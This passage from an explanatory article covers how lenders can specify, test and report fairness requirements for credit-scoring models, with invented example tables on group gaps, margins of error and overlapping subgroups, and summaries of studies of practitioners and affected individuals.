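| Requirements | Which groups to compare, by which metric, and how large a gap to accept | Each group's base rate and past selection rate | The lender lacks the group data or repayment outcomes that the metric needs |
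| Training | Which candidate model to put forward | Accuracy, gaps between groups and privacy leakage | The lender has one finished model and no evidence about alternatives |
| Validation | Whether to release the model | The required metric and its margin of error, on new people | Applicants find the faults by being wrongly refused |

### Turning "treated fairly" into a requirement

*Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a requirement that nobody could test: a loan system must ensure that "applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". Fair treatment could refer to approval rates or to any of the error rates. "Financial background" could mean income, employment history or place of residence, some of which a lender has good reason to use.

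They list four things that a requirement should name: the people to protect, the characteristics that should not affect decisions, the data that the lender may use even if some group suffers for it, and the type of fairness. It also needs a tolerance and a named person who decides. Without those, two teams could run the same test and disagree about whether the model passed. A testable version for the loan example might read:

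> Among applicants who would repay, the approval rates of groups A and B must differ by no more than five percentage points. The model may use income and existing debt, but not postcode. The risk team will test it on at least 2,000 such applicants from each group, using records kept out of training. The head of lending decides whether to release it and records the reasons.

With this wording, the lender has to start collecting data long before the test. It has to record each applicant's group and approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, to find out whether they repay. If it writes the requirement only after training, it may have to wait years for the results of those loans. Checking base rates when writing the requirements also shows whether they can all be met. If two groups have base rates of 60% and 40%, no useful model could satisfy both equalised odds and statistical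 parity.

The requirement should cover the whole system, too. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank in which one model uses nationality and place of birth to score the risk of money laundering, which regulations justify. The bank passes that score to a second model, which sets credit limits. This model never receives anyone's nationality, but it can still discriminate through the score. A tester who sees only the credit model's inputs may miss this, but it is easy to spot in the system's design.

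### Letting applicants help to write the criteria

*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta et al., 2026) studied whether people with no AI training could write their own fairness criteria. Eighteen participants each spent about 95 minutes on a credit model trained on the German Credit dataset. They described fairness in their own words and looked through the information the model used. After the researchers explained eight existing metrics, participants used an interactive tool to choose metrics, combine them or build new ones, and set the largest gap they would accept. When the tool couldn't express an idea, the researchers wrote code for it on the spot.

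The participants produced 47 criteria.

| Type of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about how the model uses information | 18 | Leave out gender, foreign worker status and telephone |
| One existing metric | 15 | Equal opportunity for unskilled workers |
| Several existing metrics together | 8 | Equal selection rates for men and women, and no decision that changes when only gender changes |
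| New outcome metric | 6 | Among people with bad credit and shorter loans, an equal chance for foreign and other workers of a good rating |

Thirteen of the 18 wanted to protect people whom the law does not specifically protect, such as those with more than two dependants. Of the 15 criteria that used one existing metric, only two concerned a legally protected characteristic. A developer who chose groups from a legal checklist would have missed most of these concerns.

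The criteria still need work before a developer can adopt them. Ten of the 18 rules about information only excluded information, which doesn't stop a model from inferring it from other data. A developer should ask what harm the participant had in mind and add a metric that would detect it. Most tolerances were between 0% and 20%, and the loan model's 10-point gap in true positive rates would fail at 0% but pass at 20%.

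Participants also judged only one model, so they did not have to choose between a smaller gap and fewer wrong decisions. Showing them a frontier, as Gupta and colleagues recommend, would give them that choice. Luo and colleagues recruited through a university, and the average participant was 31. Such a group can reveal harms a developer has overlooked, but it is too small and too unusual to decide how much weight each harm deserves.

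### Comparing candidate models during training

During training, the lender should compare its candidate models on accuracy, gaps between groups and privacy leakage together. Suppose it accepts a gap in true positive rates of up to five percentage points, and a membership inference score of up to 0.60 in any subgroup, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. The results below are invented.

| Candidate | Accuracy | True positive rates, A and B | Highest leakage score | Outcome |
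|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 86% | 90%, 80% | 0.56 | Rejected for its gap |
| Fairness repair during training | 86% | 89%, 87% | 0.69 | Rejected for leakage |
| Current model with a lower cut-off for group B | 85% | 90%, 90% | 0.56 | Put forward, if the law allows separate cut-offs |
| Private training | 83% | 86%, 74% | 0.51 | Rejected for its gap |

A lender that looked only at accuracy and the gap would pick the second candidate. If it didn't test for leakage until just before release, it would have to start again.

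The lender should also record the rejected candidate models, with the data version, settings, results and reason for rejection for each. If an applicant later claims that a less discriminatory alternative existed, the record shows what the lender knew at the time. It also shows how many models the lender tried, which a reviewer needs to know to judge whether the chosen one did well by chance. Keeping the rejected models themselves is riskier, since the second candidate would still reveal information about borrowers if someone copied it. The lender can usually rebuild a model from its settings if it still has the data.

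### Reporting the margin of error

Once the lender has used data to choose a model, those data no longer provide a neutral test of it. The final test needs people whose data were not used in training or selection, preferably recent applicants, because the mix of applicants can change over time.

Even a neutral test gives an uncertain answer, because another sample of applicants would have produced a different gap. For a gap in true positive rates, the 95% margin of error is roughly

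1.96 × √[t₁(1 − t₁)/n₁ + t₂(1 − t₂)/n₂],

where t₁ and t₂ are the two groups' true positive rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group who would repay. In the loan example, the rates are 90% of 300 people and 80% of 200. The expression under the root is 0.0003 + 0.0008 = 0.0011, which gives a margin of 6.5 points.

| Applicants tested | Would repay, A and B | Measured gap | Margin | Plausible range |
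|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30, 20 | 10 points | 21 points | −11 to 31 |
| 1,000 | 300, 200 | 10 points | 6.5 points | 3.5 to 16.5 |
| 10,000 | 3,000, 2,000 | 10 points | 2.1 points | 7.9 to 12.1 |

With 100 applicants, the true gap could be zero or even favour group B, and the formula is less reliable for samples this small. With 1,000, a gap of zero is implausible, but the lender still can't be confident that the model breaks a five-point limit.

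The requirement must therefore specify whether a model passes when the test is inconclusive. If it does, a lender can get almost any model through by testing very few people. Under a stricter rule, the lender can release the model only if the whole range is within the limit. A model with true positive rates of 90% and 87% would then need a test with about 1,950 people in each group who would repay, so the sample requirement above is set at 2,000. At a base rate of 40%, reaching 2,000 takes about 5,000 applicants from group B. Some lenders will never have that many, and they should report that their test is inconclusive.

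### Repeated splits and lucky models

The margin of error accounts only for chance in who was in the test. Chance also affects training, because a different random selection of past cases would have produced a different model. To measure both effects, developers repeatedly split the development data at random into a training part and a test part, train a model on the first, and record the gap on the second. If the gap ranges from 2 to 18 points over 50 splits, a single figure of 6 points is not very informative.

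An average over the splits is less precise than it looks because the same people appear in many of them. Fifty splits of 1,000 applicants provide less information than 50,000 different applicants would. Each split also produces a new model, so the results describe how the training method tends to behave. The model that the lender plans to release still needs its own test on untouched data.

That final test loses its value if the lender also uses it to choose a model. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and each test result has the 6.5-point margin given above. If the errors were independent, the smallest of the 20 measured gaps would average about 3.8 points. The lender would report that it had met its five-point limit, but the gap among new applicants would still average 10 points. In practice the effect is smaller, because the lender tests every model on the same people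 and the errors are therefore partly correlated. The effect grows with the number of models, and it also occurs when someone tries many metrics or groupings and reports the best result.

### Overlapping groups

Everyone belongs to several groups at once, and a model can look fair on each characteristic separately while treating people with a certain combination of characteristics badly. In this invented example, each cell shows the true positive rate among 100 people who would repay.

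| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 95% | 87.5% |
| Group B | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Both | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Women in group B have a true positive rate 15 points lower than women in group A, even though there is no gap between groups A and B overall or between men and women overall.

Checking more combinations leaves fewer people in each subgroup. Adding four age bands to this example would create 16 subgroups. If the loan data's 500 good borrowers were spread evenly among them, each would have about 31, and a comparison of two subgroups would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. With 16 separate tests at the usual 5% threshold, there would also be a 56% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. Developers can limit both problems by writing the requirement to cover only the few combinations where they most expect harm.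 They can still explore the others, but should use new data to confirm anything they find.

### How developers work in practice

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners about AI projects in 23 countries. In their main results, three used explicit fairness metrics, 12 did little or no fairness evaluation, and 11 relied on ordinary performance metrics such as accuracy. Another table in the paper gives these counts as two, eight and 16. One participant said that a model with more than 80% accuracy was fair.

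When asked how they weighed fairness against performance, usability and deadlines, 16 respondents described fairness as excluded from the decision, six as negotiable and four as a core value. One respondent called it "a cherry on top of the cake". Ten said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements.

The recruitment messages did not mention fairness, so the sample shouldn't be skewed towards people who are enthusiastic about it. However, only three participants worked in finance or banking. Others worked in fields such as remote sensing and wireless communication, where gaps between groups of people may matter much less. The interviews are good evidence that fairness testing is not a routine part of AI development, but weaker evidence about whether lenders do it.

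*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 GitHub projects that use fairness libraries. Of the 60 that addressed a practical problem such as credit approval, 83% relied on general measures such as the number of false positives, and 17% used group metrics. None used a metric for overlapping subgroups or for individuals. Some of the 83% may still have compared groups, since a developer can count false positives in each group and subtract.

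Das and colleagues also sorted 4,212 messages in which developers discussed problems with the libraries, and assigned 55% to "requirement analysis", a very broad category that includes questions about datasets (33% of all messages) and requests for opinions (20%). Only about 2% of all messages concerned the meaning of fairness itself, so the 55% figure is not evidence of widespread confusion about what fairness means.

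People who start with a toolkit instead of a requirement may change the task to suit the toolkit, as an earlier experiment found. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, asked 11 practitioners to build a model that would help teachers allocate tutoring, then watched them try Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 for the first time. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. Seven practitioners had planned to predict a number, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. Most copied example code, and only one thought through what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute would imply.

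The practitioners were newcomers working under time pressure, so experienced users would probably do better. But time pressure is also normal at work. In a survey by Deng and colleagues, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem, and only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness.

### Whether early requirements or late testing matters more

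Ramadan and colleagues argue that most research on software fairness tests existing systems and so neglects a root cause of discrimination, the failure to specify what fair behaviour would be. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) similarly recommends defining requirements explicitly and tracing them throughout a system's life. The COMPAS dispute supports this view, because ProPublica and Northpointe judged the tool by different metrics. Agreeing on a metric before courts used the tool would at least have settled what it was supposed to achieve.

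The case for waiting to measure fairness is that developers often don't know enough at the start. According to *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026), practitioners often disagree about which notion of fairness applies and how to balance it against accuracy. Ten of the people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed based their fairness requirements on problems they found in the data, such as groups with too few records. Boufaied and colleagues recommend defining fairness early but also conclude that requirements emerge from the data as a project goes on. Some faults, such as the adverse impact at pymetrics, appear only once a system is in use.

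None of these works compares projects that set requirements early with projects that relied on later tests, so the claim that one approach prevents more harm is untested. Ramadan and colleagues propose software to help developers write and check requirements, but their paper only presents a plan for building it.

The two sides disagree less if each decision has its own deadline. The lender has to decide at the start which groups and outcomes to record and who will be responsible, because it can't easily recover missing data later. It can leave the tolerance open until it has seen a frontier on the development data, but it must fix both the metric and the tolerance before anyone sees the final test results. Otherwise, a lender that found a 10-point gap in true positive rates and a three-point gap in precision could claim that precision had been its metric from the start. If the lender later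 has a good reason to change the metric, it should record who agreed to the change and run the test again on new applicants.
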